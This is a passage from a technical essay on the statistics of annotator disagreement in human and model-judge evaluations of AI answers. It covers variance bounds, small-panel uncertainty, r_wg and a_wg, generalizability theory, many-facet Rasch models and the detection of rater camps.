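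Whole-number scores also have a floor. If the mean is 1.25, the annotators can't all have given the same score. Let $f$ be the mean rounded down to a whole number. No whole number lies strictly between $f$ and $f+1$, so $(x-f)(x-f-1)$ is never negative, and the same steps give

$$\text{variance}\ge (u-f)(f+1-u)$$

*Formal Definition of QoE Metrics* (Hoßfeld, Heegaard and colleagues, 2016) gives both limits in an equivalent form. QoE stands for "quality of experience", a field in which panels rate things such as phone calls, videos and web pages, often from 1 to 5.

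Answer 4 is exactly at the floor, because its variance, calculated by dividing by $k$, is 0.1875, which equals 0.25 × 0.75. The only four whole-number scores that average 1.25 are three 1s and a 2, so the standard deviation of 0.50 adds nothing to the mean. At a mean of 3.25, four annotators could have a standard deviation anywhere from 0.50 (with scores of 3, 3, 3 and 4) to 2.06 (with 5, 5, 2 and 1), so the 1.50 for answers 2 and 5 adds information that the mean doesn't give.

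### Why middling answers show more spread

Hoßfeld, Schatz and Egger proposed in 2011 that the variance in a study is a fixed fraction of the ceiling:

$$\text{variance}(u)=a\,(u-L)(H-u)$$

The fraction $a$ lies between 0 and 1 and is the same for every item in the study. On a graph of variance against mean score, the formula draws an arch that is highest in the middle of the scale. To estimate $a$, researchers choose the value that minimizes the squared gaps between the arch and the observed variances. If item $i$ has variance $v_i$ and ceiling $c_i$, that value is

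$$a=\frac{\sum_i c_i v_i}{\sum_i c_i^2}$$

For the six answers, with variances divided by $k$, $a$ is 25.46/63.89, or about 0.40. The formula then predicts a variance of 1.59 for an answer with a mean of 3. Of the two such answers in the table, answer 3 has a higher variance than predicted (2.50) and answer 6 has a lower one (0.50). Six answers are too few to test the hypothesis, but they show how an evaluator might use it.

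Hoßfeld and Heegaard's team fitted ratings of speech quality and got an $a$ of only 0.12, which implies a standard deviation of 0.70 in the middle of a 1-to-5 scale. Converting scores from a 0-to-6 scale to a 1-to-5 scale doesn't change $a$, because it shrinks the variance and the maximum possible variance by the same factor. Researchers can therefore use $a$ to compare studies that used different scales. But people may score differently when they actually use another scale, and Hoßfeld and colleagues note that $a$ did change with the scale in studies of speech.

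On a yes/no scale, $a$ is always 1. If a share $p$ of annotators answers yes, coded as 1, and the rest answer no, coded as 0, the variance is $p(1-p)$, which equals the ceiling, $(p-0)(1-p)$. Hoßfeld and colleagues describe this as maximum diversity of ratings, but it follows from arithmetic and would hold even if the annotators agreed on nearly every item. For a yes/no rubric, the per-item standard deviation gives no information beyond the percentage who said yes.

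Because of the arch, answers with middling averages tend to show more spread under any rubric, clear or unclear. *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (Homan, Korn and colleagues, 2024) reports this pattern in social media comments that people had rated on five levels of toxicity, where raters agreed more about comments at either extreme. Model judges' scores show a similar pattern. If a team sorts its answers by standard deviation to find faults in its rubric, many at the top of the list may just be mediocre. A rubric will also look clearer when a team tries it on a strong model whose answers average 4.5 than on a weaker model whose answers average 3. Comparing answers with similar means avoids much of this problem.

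But a mean can fall in the middle of the scale because the annotators disagree. No one gave answer 3 a score of 3. It averaged out there because A and B thought it poor and C and D thought it good. Allowing for the mean would hide some of the disagreement that the evaluator is looking for. The fitted arch can help the evaluator decide which answers to examine, but it isn't a reason to dismiss the spread on an answer with a mean of 3.

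Fotio Tiotsop, Mizdos and colleagues (2021) raise a different objection in *Modeling and estimating the subjects’ diversity of opinions in video quality assessment*. An estimate from the arch depends heavily on the circumstances of the study, so they consider it a good check on one experiment's data but a poor measure of how confusing a particular video is. To look for signs of confusion in the videos themselves, they took the 50 videos with the least spread in viewers' scores and the 50 with the most in five datasets, and compared how closely three automatic quality measures agreed on each group. For videos damaged by compression, the measures agreed more closely on the group with the least spread, although in two of the datasets the difference could have been chance. Videos damaged in transmission showed no clear pattern. Some of the spread thus seems to come from the item, whatever the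 instructions.

### How uncertain the spread is with few annotators

The standard deviation of four scores only roughly estimates what a large panel would show. Fotio Tiotsop and colleagues model the observed standard deviation as an underlying value plus an error. The underlying value is the standard deviation that an unlimited number of viewers would produce on a continuous scale, and the error comes from having few viewers and making them choose whole numbers. In one experiment, all 24 viewers gave a video the same score, so the standard deviation was zero. The researchers attribute this to the coarse scale, since 24 people would be very unlikely to pick exactly the same point on a continuous one.

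If scores follow a normal distribution, the 95% confidence interval for the underlying standard deviation $\sigma$ is

$$s\sqrt{\frac{k-1}{\chi^2_{0.975}}}\;\le\;\sigma\;\le\; s\sqrt{\frac{k-1}{\chi^2_{0.025}}}$$

where $\chi^2_{0.975}$ and $\chi^2_{0.025}$ are the points below which 97.5% and 2.5% of a chi-squared distribution with $k-1$ degrees of freedom lie. For an observed standard deviation of 1.5, the intervals are as follows.

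| Annotators | Lower limit | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.85 | 5.59 |
| 10 | 1.03 | 2.74 |
| 25 | 1.17 | 2.09 |
| 100 | 1.32 | 1.74 |

An underlying standard deviation of 5.59 is impossible on a scale from 1 to 5. The maximum is 2, which occurs when half the population gives 1s and half gives 5s. The formula can exceed this because it assumes a normal distribution, which is unbounded and so allows scores such as −4 or 11. The upper limit for 25 annotators is also slightly too high. Even when capped at the maximum, the range for four annotators runs from 0.85 to 2, which covers everything from ordinary differences of about a point to complete polarization.

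Small panels can also miss a split. Suppose half of all possible annotators would score an answer 5 and the other half would score it 1. In a random panel of four, there is a one-in-eight chance that everyone gives the same score, which makes the standard deviation zero. With ten annotators, the chance falls to one in 512.

Slips cause the opposite error. Suppose every annotator who reads the answers properly gives each one a 4, but one score in 20 is a slip that comes out as a 1. With four annotators per answer, about 17% of the answers will contain exactly one slip and have a standard deviation of 1.50, the same as answer 5. In a set of 1,000 answers, about 170 will therefore look disputed when there is no real disagreement.

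The spread averaged over many answers is much less uncertain. Suppose four independent annotators score each of 100 answers, and the mean per-item variance (the numerator in alpha's variance form) has a square root of 1.5. The interval then runs from about 1.39 to 1.63, assuming the same underlying spread for every answer. A panel of four can therefore measure overall disagreement quite well, even though it can't reliably identify which answers the annotators disagree about most.

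### When annotators score the disputed answers again

Items that an evaluator picks for their high spread tend to show less spread when a second panel scores them, an example of *regression to the mean*. The observed spread is partly due to chance, and picking the items with the highest spread favors those on which chance raised it. The second panel's chance errors are as likely to lower the spread as to raise it.

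Suppose every answer in a large set has an underlying standard deviation of exactly 1 and four annotators score each one. If the scores are normally distributed, about a tenth of the answers will have an observed standard deviation above 1.44 and another tenth will have one below 0.44. If four new annotators score the top tenth, the new standard deviations will average about 0.92, the same as for all the other answers. (The average is below 1 because a standard deviation calculated from a few scores is slightly too low on average.) An evaluator who took the top tenth for the most disputed answers would therefore be mistaken. In real data, some answers do divide annotators more than others, so the standard deviations of the selected answers will usually fall only part of the way to the average for the whole set.

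In *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025), annotators scored how subjective texts were, and two of them later rescored 250 of the texts. The annotators' first scores for these texts correlated weakly, at 0.089 for one pair, while the two annotators' second scores correlated at 0.678. Scores changed most for the texts with the largest initial disagreements, some of which exceeded 50 points. Regression to the mean would produce this pattern even if neither annotator had come to understand the task better. Scores also changed, mostly by up to 25 points, for texts on which the annotators had first been within three points of each other, so ordinary fluctuation was large.

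Chance may not explain all of the improvement. The two annotators' second scores agreed more closely with each other than with their own first scores, which suggests that they had come to judge the texts more similarly. But the dataset's creators had chosen texts partly for their extreme first disagreements, which also weakens any correlation with the first scores.

The same effect can make a rewritten rubric look successful. If a team finds its 50 most disputed answers, rewrites the rubric and rescores only those 50, the spread of scores will probably fall even if the new wording is no clearer. A fair test needs a comparison group, such as a second panel that scores the same 50 answers with the old rubric.

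### More answers or more annotators

Most teams can afford a fixed number of scores and must decide how to divide them. For a model's average score, more answers are usually better. If $N$ answers each receive $K$ scores, the answers' true quality varies with variance $\sigma_b^2$, and scores for the same answer vary with variance $\sigma_w^2$, then the standard error of the average is

$$\sqrt{\frac{\sigma_b^2}{N}+\frac{\sigma_w^2}{NK}}$$

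provided that all the scores are independent. With a budget of 1,000 scores, the second term is the same however the team divides them, but the first term shrinks as $N$ grows. In the six-answer table, the two variances are about 0.99 and 1.46. With those values, the standard error is 0.05 for 1,000 answers scored once, 0.07 for 250 answers scored four times and 0.11 for 100 answers scored ten times.

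Khashabi, Stanovsky and colleagues (2021), in *GENIE Toward Reproducible and Standardized Human Evaluation for Text Generation*, found the same thing in practice. On three different days, they had three annotators score each of 360 answers from a question-answering model. In samples drawn from these scores, the average was steadier with one score per answer than with three scores per answer on a third as many answers. *GENIE* adopted single scoring for its leaderboards. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) cites a supporting theoretical result by Dorner and Hardt for some comparisons between models. Under certain assumptions about yes/no comparisons, labeling new items can be better than relabeling old ones if the budget is large enough. However, one score per answer gives no information about disagreement between annotators.

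Recent work supports using more annotators when the range of opinion matters. Homan and colleagues used seven real datasets to simulate scores from a large pool of raters, a model that matched those raters perfectly and a slightly worse model, then checked how reliably an evaluation could tell the two models apart. The best split between items and raters per item depended on how they compared the models. More items helped when they counted the items on which each model came closer to the human average, while more raters helped when they measured each model's average distance from the human scores. This is because an unstable human average directly affects that distance but often doesn't change which model is closer on an item. With the distance measure, even 1,000 items needed at least 25 scores each.

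Pandita, Korn and colleagues (2026), in *Forest vs Tree*, extended the simulations to categories such as "toxic" and "not toxic". For every dataset, a total of 1,000 scores or fewer was enough on at least one measure, and the successful design with the fewest scores almost always had more than ten raters per item. These totals depend on the size of the simulated gap between models, so they are not general recommendations. Based on the results, Korn and Welty (2026), in *Building better AI benchmarks*, recommend more items for checking models against the majority vote and more raters for capturing the range of opinion. In their view, the usual three to five raters are often too few.

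Those simulations treat every score as if it came from a different person. But each annotator scores many items and brings the same habits to all of them, and adding items doesn't average those habits out. Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, kept track of who gave each score. One of their datasets has 350 chatbot conversations, all rated for safety by the same 123 people. With a budget of 1,000 scores and a distance measure, the best design needed 100 raters per conversation when the simulation kept each rater's scores together, and 40 when it didn't. In another dataset, whose raters each rated batches of 20 comments, keeping each rater's scores together raised the budget needed to compare models by accuracy from 500 scores to 2,500.

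These studies all aim to tell two models apart. *Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions* (Kohli, 2026) comes closer to the question of which items people disagree about. Kohli used 3,113 pairs of sentences, for which 100 people had each judged whether one sentence follows from the other, contradicts it or does neither. Kohli trained language models on the judgments of 3, 5, 10, 20, 50 or 100 people per pair and tested them on new pairs. About ten annotators per pair were enough for most of the possible improvement in predicting the share of people who chose each label. Predicting which pairs people would disagree about took between 20 and 50. Kohli notes that the exact numbers apply to this task and its three labels. But a model can average out errors over about 2,000 training pairs, while an evaluator who relies on one answer's scores cannot, so 20 annotators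 is hardly excessive for judging a single answer.

Few teams can afford 20 annotators for every answer. It is cheaper to have three or four people score a large set, then have a new panel of 20 score the answers with the most spread and a random sample of the rest. The selection effect doesn't bias the new panel's scores, and the random sample shows how many disputes the small panel missed.

### Other measures for a single answer

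Organizational psychologists, who often average several people's ratings of a manager or a workplace, have developed other measures of agreement on one item. O'Neill (2017), in *An Overview of Interrater Agreement on Likert Scales for Researchers and Practitioners*, compares eight of them. The most common is $r_{wg}$, which James and colleagues introduced in 1984. It compares the variance with what random scoring would produce:

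$$r_{wg}=1-\frac{s^2}{(A^2-1)/12}$$

where $A$ is the number of options on the scale. With five options, scores chosen blindly and evenly have a variance of 2. Answer 2 has a variance of 2.25, so its $r_{wg}$ is 1 − 2.25/2, or −0.13. James and colleagues advised replacing negative values with zero, but that would hide the difference between answer 2 and answer 3, which has a value of −0.67. A variant written $r^*_{wg}$ keeps the negative values, or else replaces the 2 with 4, the largest possible variance on the scale. With that replacement, answer 2 gets 0.44.

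Researchers often take 0.70 as the threshold for good agreement on this family of measures, a figure O'Neill traces to a telephone call in 1987. How much disagreement meets this threshold depends on the version of the measure. The standard deviation can be as high as 0.77 in the original version, and as high as 1.10 in the version that compares the variance of the scores with the largest possible variance.

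*Beyond LLM-as-a-Judge* (Alam, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) measures agreement on AI-related text tasks, such as translation and summarization, with $r^*_{wg}$, which compares the variance of the scores with the largest possible variance. Two annotators scored each of 8,617 items from 1 to 5 on four qualities. The paper calls their overall agreement of 0.84 high, but the scores averaged 4.33, close to the top of the scale. Two people who ignored the texts and drew scores at random from a distribution with a standard deviation of 1 would average 0.75 on this measure.

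Agreement in the same study was lowest for paraphrases, at 0.73, and highest for headlines, at 0.89. The paper attributes the low figure partly to the subjectivity of judging paraphrases. Paraphrases also had a lower average score (3.84, against 4.41 for headlines), which left more room for disagreement. The variance for paraphrases was about 2.5 times that for headlines, but the ratio falls to about 1.5 when each variance is divided by the largest variance possible at the task's average score. This correction is rough because it uses one average for a whole task, but it suggests that a good part of the difference came from where the scores fell on the scale.

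Brown and Hauenstein designed $a_{wg}$ to make this correction for each item. It compares the variance with the ceiling at the item's own mean:

$$a_{wg}=1-\frac{2s^2}{(u-L)(H-u)\,\frac{k}{k-1}}$$

For answer 2, the denominator is 3.94 × 4/3, or 5.25, and $a_{wg}$ is 1 − 4.50/5.25, or 0.14. A value of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means the variance is half its ceiling, and −1 means the variance has reached its ceiling. $a_{wg}$ is 1 minus twice the fraction from the 2011 hypothesis. Answer 2's variance is 43% of its ceiling, so $a_{wg}$ is 1 − 2 × 0.43, or 0.14.

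The measure needs at least four annotators on a five-point scale, and it doesn't work when the mean is near either end. If one of four annotators gives a 5, the mean is at least 2, so scores with a lower mean can't reach the ceiling. The value of 0.60 for answer 4 therefore can't be compared with the others, even though its scores of 1, 1, 1, 2 look like close agreement. Many of the best and worst answers in an evaluation will have means outside the usable range.

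The *average deviation* avoids any assumption about random scoring. It is the mean distance of the scores from their average:

$$AD=\frac{1}{k}\sum_j |x_j-u|$$

For answer 2, the average distance from the mean is (1.75 + 0.75 + 1.25 + 1.25)/4, or 1.25. *Registered report protocol*, a plan for a study of how far reviewers agree on grant applications, uses this measure because it doesn't need a model of random scores. One extreme score affects it less than it affects the standard deviation, because the distances aren't squared. An evaluator can reduce that effect further by measuring distances from the median instead of the mean. The result is 1.25 for answer 2 and 0.75 for answer 5, which distinguishes an answer that split the annotators into two camps from an answer with a single outlier. Burke and Dunlap proposed a limit of one-sixth of the number of options, or 0.83 on a five-point scale.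 Answer 5 is within that limit, but answer 2 is over it. Because a single extreme score has less influence, an evaluator who relies on this measure could overlook a lone annotator who noticed a real error.

All the measures so far assume equal steps between scores, but Seufert doubts that "bad" and "poor" are as far apart as "fair" and "good". *Entropy* avoids the assumption by ignoring distances altogether. If $p_c$ is the share of annotators who gave score $c$,

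$$\text{entropy}=-\sum_c p_c\log_2 p_c$$

Entropy is zero when everyone gives the same score and rises as the scores spread evenly over more options. For answer 2, the shares are a half, a quarter and a quarter, so the entropy is 1.5 bits.

| Answer | Scores | Standard deviation | $r_{wg}$ | $a_{wg}$ | Average deviation, from mean | Average deviation, from median | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
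| 1 | 5, 5, 5, 5 | 0 | 1.00 | Undefined | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 5, 4, 2, 2 | 1.50 | −0.13 | 0.14 | 1.25 | 1.25 | 1.50 |
| 3 | 2, 1, 4, 5 | 1.83 | −0.67 | −0.25 | 1.50 | 1.50 | 2.00 |
| 4 | 1, 1, 1, 2 | 0.50 | 0.88 | (0.60) | 0.38 | 0.25 | 0.81 |
| 5 | 4, 4, 4, 1 | 1.50 | −0.13 | 0.14 | 1.13 | 0.75 | 0.81 |
| 6 | 3, 4, 3, 2 | 0.82 | 0.67 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.50 |

Entropy suits labels without an order, but for scores it ignores how far apart they are. Answers 2 and 6 both have an entropy of 1.5 bits, although the annotators were within a point or so of each other on answer 6 and split into two camps on answer 2. The entropies of answers 4 and 5 are also equal to each other, because three annotators agreed on each answer and one did not.

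For most purposes, the standard deviation and the counts of each score are enough. Annotators can read the standard deviation in points on their own scale, and $r_{wg}$ adds no information because it depends only on the variance and the number of options. The average deviation from the median is also useful when slips are common.

O'Neill's review also describes a measure relevant to criteria, $r_{wg(p)}$, for use when an evaluator suspects that a panel contains two groups. It replaces the overall variance with the average variance *within* the groups. With A and B in one group and C and D in the other, the value rises from −0.13 to 0.88 for answer 2 and from −0.67 to 0.75 for answer 3. It stays at −0.13 for answer 5, because C and D are in the same group but gave scores of 4 and 1. The grouping accounts for the disagreement on answers 2 and 3 but not on answer 5. O'Neill warns that such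 groups are hard to identify in advance and that searching for them in the scores can turn up groupings that are due to chance. For example, putting D alone in a group would remove the disagreement on answer 5 too. A grouping is only convincing if the evaluator had a reason to expect it, or if the same annotators side with each other on many other answers.

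## Separating severity from different criteria

D has the lowest average in the six-answer table, which could come from harsh marking, the slip on answer 5 or a criterion that counts against these answers. To find out how much of a panel's disagreement is severity, evaluators compare the annotators across all the answers they scored. They can use the model behind the intraclass correlation, which splits each score into the overall mean, an item effect, an annotator effect and a remainder. For example, B gave answer 3 a score of 1. The overall mean is 3.125, answer 3 averages 0.125 below it, and B averages 0.04 above it. The predicted score is therefore 3.04, and the remainder is −2.04. The same subtraction gives the remainders for all 24 scores.

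| Answer | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.21 | −0.04 | −0.04 | 0.29 |
| 2 | 1.54 | 0.71 | −1.29 | −0.96 |
| 3 | −1.21 | −2.04 | 0.96 | 2.29 |
| 4 | −0.46 | −0.29 | −0.29 | 1.04 |
| 5 | 0.54 | 0.71 | 0.71 | −1.96 |
| 6 | −0.21 | 0.96 | −0.04 | −0.71 |

If the annotators differed only in severity, each by a constant amount, every remainder would be zero. Answers 2 and 3 account for 68% of the sum of squared remainders, and answer 5 accounts for another 20%.

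The *variance components* put a size on each part. Stanford AIMS Lab calculates them from the same mean squares as the intraclass correlation. With four annotators and six answers, the components for items, annotators and the remainder are

$$\sigma_s^2=\frac{5.675-1.697}{4}=0.99,\qquad \sigma_r^2=\frac{0.264-1.697}{6}=-0.24,\qquad \sigma_e^2=1.70$$

A variance can't be negative, but the annotator estimate falls below zero because the four averages are closer together than they would usually be by chance. The remainder alone should give them a variance of about 1.70/6, or 0.28, but their actual variance is 0.04. Researchers normally report such an estimate as zero. *Language-model ratings of depression reflect the rater more than the patient* (2026), which splits scores into 31 components, keeps the negative values while calculating the other components and sets them to zero only at the end.

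The disagreement in the table therefore doesn't come from differences in severity. For comparison, the second column below shows the same scores rearranged within each row so that A always gives the highest and D the lowest.

| Component | Original table | Rearranged table |
|---|---|---|
| Items | 0.99 | 1.24 |
| Annotators | 0 | 0.74 |
| Remainder | 1.70 | 0.72 |

An estimate of zero from six answers doesn't prove that the annotators are equally severe. An annotator's average has a standard error of about 0.53 points here, so a real difference of half a point could easily go unnoticed.

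When every annotator scores every answer, a harsh annotator raises the per-item standard deviation by a similar amount on all answers, except near the ends of the scale. Severity therefore can't explain why answer 3 has more spread than answer 6. In many projects, though, each answer goes to a different small group of annotators from a large pool. An answer that happens to get one harsh and one lenient annotator will look more disputed than it is.

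### What the remainder contains

D's remainder of −1.96 on answer 5 comes from a slip, and B's −2.04 on answer 3 comes from scoring by accuracy, but the numbers alone don't reveal these causes. The remainder combines annotator-by-item interaction (a person's consistent tendency to rate a particular answer higher or lower than their general severity predicts) with inconsistency that would vanish or change if the person scored again. No statistical method can separate the two when each annotator scores each answer only once.

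Scoring the answers twice can separate stable disagreement from inconsistency. Suppose all four annotators score the answers again a month later, and the only change is that D reads answer 5 properly and gives it a 4. Half the average squared difference between the first and second scores estimates the variance due to inconsistency. Only one of the 24 pairs of scores differs, by 3 points, so the estimate is 9/48, or 0.19. The annotator-by-item interaction is then about 1.31, so most of the disagreement is stable. This method assumes that annotators don't remember their first scores, and it would count a misreading that D repeats as interaction.

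### Generalizability theory

*Generalizability theory*, which Lee Cronbach and colleagues set out in 1972, extends this arithmetic to designs with more sources of variation. If several AI models answer the same prompts and several annotators score all the results, the variance has seven components. Models, prompts and annotators have one each, each pair of them has one for its interaction, and the last covers the interaction of all three, together with slips. Once an evaluator has estimated the components, a further calculation called a *D-study* predicts how reliable a different design would be. For ranking models with $n_p$ prompts and $n_r$ annotators, the reliability is

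$$G=\frac{\sigma_m^2}{\sigma_m^2+\dfrac{\sigma_{mp}^2}{n_p}+\dfrac{\sigma_{mr}^2}{n_r}+\dfrac{\sigma_{mpr}^2}{n_p n_r}}$$

where $\sigma_m^2$ is the variance between models and the other terms are its interactions with prompts ($p$) and annotators ($r$). Severity is absent, because a harsh annotator who scores every model lowers them all equally. The term $\sigma_{mr}^2$ measures how far annotators favor different models, and only more annotators can reduce it.

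In *Two Emojis of Difference*, Sadab and Sakhawat (2026) applied the theory to their own benchmark. Eight AI models summarized the emotion of 290 Bangla sentences in one to five emojis, and three fluent speakers scored all 2,320 summaries from 1 to 5. The annotators differed greatly in severity, with average scores of 2.86, 4.35 and 3.31. In an analysis that left out differences between the models, annotators accounted for 29.1% of the variance, the interaction between annotators and sentences for 22.9%, and the residual for 32.6%.

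Correcting for severity would not have settled the ranking, because the annotators also ordered the models differently. Claude-3-Haiku came first when Sadab and Sakhawat left out one annotator and last when they left out another. Much of this disagreement came from how the annotators treated the number of emojis. One gave about a third of a point more for each additional emoji, another gave less than a tenth, and the third showed no clear preference. The question was how well the emojis captured the sentence's emotion, which left open whether more emojis should score higher.

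The usual significance test, which treats these three annotators as the only ones of interest, found a difference in 19 of the 28 pairs of models, but a test that treated them as a sample from a larger population found none. The D-study estimate of $G$ was 0.34. Raising it to 0.80 would take an estimated 27 annotators, and three could not reach that level however many sentences they scored. The figure of 27 is probably too low. The mean square for models (11.85) is smaller than the one for the model-by-annotator interaction (20.25), so the usual formula gives a negative estimate of the variance between models, and there may be no stable ranking to find, even with more annotators.

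### The many-facet Rasch model

Adding and subtracting points works badly near the ends of a scale. Annotator E, who judges as A does but a point lower, can't go below 1. E and A therefore give answer 4 the same score, and the additive model mistakes this for an interaction. The *many-facet Rasch model*, which Linacre developed in 1989 and language testers use widely, avoids the problem by modeling the odds of each score instead of the score itself:

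$$\log\frac{P(\text{score }k)}{P(\text{score }k-1)}=\theta_i-\rho_j-\delta_d-\tau_k$$

The quality of answer $i$ is $\theta_i$, the severity of annotator $j$ is $\rho_j$, and $\delta_d$ is the difficulty of scoring well on dimension $d$, such as accuracy or clarity. The threshold $\tau_k$ is the difficulty of the step from score $k-1$ to score $k$. If the right-hand side is 0.5 for a particular answer and the step from 3 to 4, an annotator choosing between those two scores will give the 4 about 62% of the time. For an annotator one unit more severe, the right-hand side is −0.5 and the share is about 38%.

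A computer estimates all the values together. In the basic version, an annotator's estimated severity is the value that makes the model's predicted scores for that person add up to their actual total. If everyone has scored the same answers, ranking the annotators by severity reproduces the order of their averages. The model is more useful when they have scored different answers, because it adjusts for the quality of the answers each person scored. The sets must overlap, though. If one group scores 100 answers and another group scores a different 100, a low average in the first group could mean harsh annotators or poor answers.

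*Fit statistics* measure how well the model predicts each annotator's scores. If $E$ is the expected score and $V$ its expected variance, then over the $n$ scores that an annotator gave,

$$\text{outfit}=\frac{1}{n}\sum\frac{(x-E)^2}{V},\qquad \text{infit}=\frac{\sum(x-E)^2}{\sum V}$$

Infit and outfit should both be near 1. Higher values mean the scores are more erratic than the model predicts, and lower values mean they are more regular. *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (Cong, Hahn and colleagues, 2026) uses the conventional range of 0.5 to 1.5. Suppose the model expects D to give answer 5 a 4, with a variance of 0.8. D's actual score of 1 is 3 points lower, so it contributes 3²/0.8, or 11.3, to the sum. If the other five scores contribute 1 each, D's outfit is 16.3/6, or 2.7, so one slip is enough to flag an annotator who has scored only six answers.

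An annotator who scores consistently by an unusual criterion also gets a high infit value. If nine annotators score by accuracy and a tenth scores by clarity, the tenth will look erratic. Jin and Eckes (2022) found infit unsuitable for detecting annotators who keep to the middle of the scale.

The thresholds give more direct evidence about the rubric's scale. They should rise from one score to the next. Where they don't, at least one score is never the most likely choice, whatever the answer's quality, which suggests that annotators don't treat it as a separate level. In *Rating the Raters*, Sachdeva and Boudol (2026) had nine AI models answer ten questions about how hateful social media comments were. The models agreed fairly well on the question about violence (alpha = 0.758), but its thresholds were out of order. The questionnaire's creators had found this kind of problem in human answers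 about genocide and cut the options from five to two.

The model assumes that a harsh annotator is equally harsh on every answer and every dimension, that one underlying quality explains the scores, and that annotators work independently. In *Examining Rater Effects in TestDaF Writing and Speaking Performance Assessments*, Eckes found that examiners in a German-language test were fairly consistent in their overall ratings but substantially less consistent in how they treated different writing criteria or speaking tasks. A panel that splits over accuracy and clarity breaks the assumption of a single quality, and the estimated quality of answers 2 and 3 then falls between the two camps' views and matches neither. Most statisticians would respond by adding terms to the model. Sachdeva and Boudol explain that researchers in the Rasch tradition instead keep the model fixed and treat a poor fit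 as information about the questions, the annotators or the quality being measured.

But a poor fit doesn't show which of these is the cause. Cong and colleagues fitted the model to scores that eight people had given 1,600 machine-written news summaries. After allowing for severity and the dimension scored, the typical gap between actual and predicted scores was still about 0.9 points on a 1-to-5 scale. They averaged the size of these gaps for each summary and dimension to find hard-to-judge cases, and they warn that a large average can reflect disagreement, a badly specified model or structure the model leaves out. Coherence had the largest share of hard cases (57%) and relevance the smallest (43%). This may be because "coherence" is the vaguer word, or because people have a clear idea of it but differ in how much disorder they will accept.

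### Correcting scores for severity: the OpenAI summaries

*Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation* (Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish, 2026) tested whether such corrections change conclusions about AI models. The data came from OpenAI's 2020 research on using human feedback to train summarization models. Fifteen trained annotators had scored summaries of 639 news articles for coverage, accuracy, coherence and overall quality, each on a scale from 1 to 7. The summaries came from 17 model versions, human writers and a baseline that copied each article's first three sentences.

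Their version of the model gave each annotator separate thresholds, so it could also detect people who avoid the ends of the scale. Three annotators were consistently lenient and three were mostly severe. Rater 10, one of the severe ones, also kept to the middle of the scale for many of the systems.

T5, an 11-billion-parameter model trained on example summaries, had the highest raw average, followed by another model trained on examples and then one trained with human feedback. After the correction, two models trained with human feedback took the top two places, ahead of T5 and the human-written summaries, while the weakest models stayed near the bottom. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish attribute the rise of one of the top two to the severe annotators who had scored it, including Rater 10.

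The new ranking is less secure than the finding that the annotators differed. The researchers fitted the model to each system separately because they could not estimate a single model for all the systems. Each fit measures an annotator's severity only relative to the other annotators in it, so if everyone who scored a system was harsh, their harshness would look like poor quality. Comparing quality across separate fits requires a common zero point, and the paper doesn't describe how to set one. Many summaries also had only one annotator. The researchers call the work a proof of concept, and they had no independent measure of quality to show that the corrected order was closer to the truth.

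Individual annotators' estimated severity also varied from one system to another. Some of this variation is noise from small samples. Any real variation would be annotator-by-system interaction, which could come from annotators using different criteria. The rubric allowed this by telling them that overall quality could include the other three dimensions and any others they felt were important. Correcting for severity can't remove differences that come from that instruction.

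### Looking for camps

Correlations between annotators are a simple way to look for shared criteria. The correlation coefficient measures whether two people's scores rise and fall together, and it ignores a constant difference in severity. E and A give different scores to five of the six answers, but their scores correlate at 0.98. The scores of the four annotators in the table correlate as follows.

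| | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.47 | 0.02 |
| B | | 0.46 | −0.12 |
| C | | | 0.57 |

A and B clearly belong together. C and D are less clearly a pair, because the slip on answer 5 leaves C's correlation with D only slightly higher than its correlation with A or B. Without that answer, C and D correlate at 0.87, and no correlation between annotators from different pairs exceeds 0.44.

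All these correlations partly reflect opinions that all the annotators share, such as the high scores for answer 1. Correlating the remainders removes this shared part. The remainders correlate at 0.74 for A and B and 0.29 for C and D, while the four correlations between a member of one pair and a member of the other lie between −0.52 and −0.91. This contrast is partly automatic, because the remainders for each answer must add up to zero, so if one annotator's remainder is positive, at least one other must be negative.

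Six answers are far too few to show that annotators fall into two camps, and the camps are believable here only because the example was built with them. If the scores are roughly normal, the 95% confidence interval for the correlation between A and B runs from 0.33 to 0.99, and the one for C and D runs from −0.46 to 0.94. If four people scored six answers at random, at least one pair would have a correlation above 0.81 about one time in seven.

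Torgerson and Green (1950), psychologists at the Educational Testing Service, met the same difficulty with real essay grades. In *A Factor Analysis of English Essay Readers*, they correlated the grades that 20 readers gave 38 essays. They then applied *factor analysis*, which looks for a few underlying dimensions that could produce a large set of correlations. Researchers usually use it to find test questions that people answer alike, but it can also find readers who grade alike. Torgerson and Green found one large factor that all the readers shared and three weak ones that suggested schools of thought, but they conceded that the weak factors could be chance groupings. With 38 essays, two readers whose grading is unrelated can easily show a correlation of 0.3 or -0.3 by chance.

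Diederich, French and Carlton later ran a much larger study at ETS, *Factors in Judgments of Writing Ability* (1961), in which 53 readers graded 300 papers by college freshmen on a nine-point scale. The readers were English teachers, social scientists, natural scientists, writers and editors, lawyers and business executives. With 300 papers, chance correlations between readers rarely exceed about 0.11, so groups of readers are much easier to distinguish from noise.

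Every paper received at least five different grades, and 94% received at least seven of the nine possible grades. With 53 readers, though, a few stray grades are enough to fill most of the scale. The median correlation between readers is a better measure of agreement, and at 0.31 it is low. Even so, if 0.31 is typical of all the pairs, the Spearman–Brown formula gives a reliability of about 0.96 for the average of all 53 grades.

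Diederich and colleagues found that more than half of the variability in the grades was random or peculiar to individual readers. The rest reflected substantial common agreement on merit and five schools of thought among the readers. Haswell (2014), in *Review Essay*, lists the corresponding qualities as ideas, mechanics, organization, wording and flavor, and notes that the analysis drew on the readers' comments as well as their grades. From grades alone, an analyst can tell that certain readers grade alike, but not which qualities they value.

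The schools only partly matched the readers' professions. Readers in each field agreed slightly better with the English teachers than with one another, so an evaluator who grouped readers by occupation would have missed most of the pattern.

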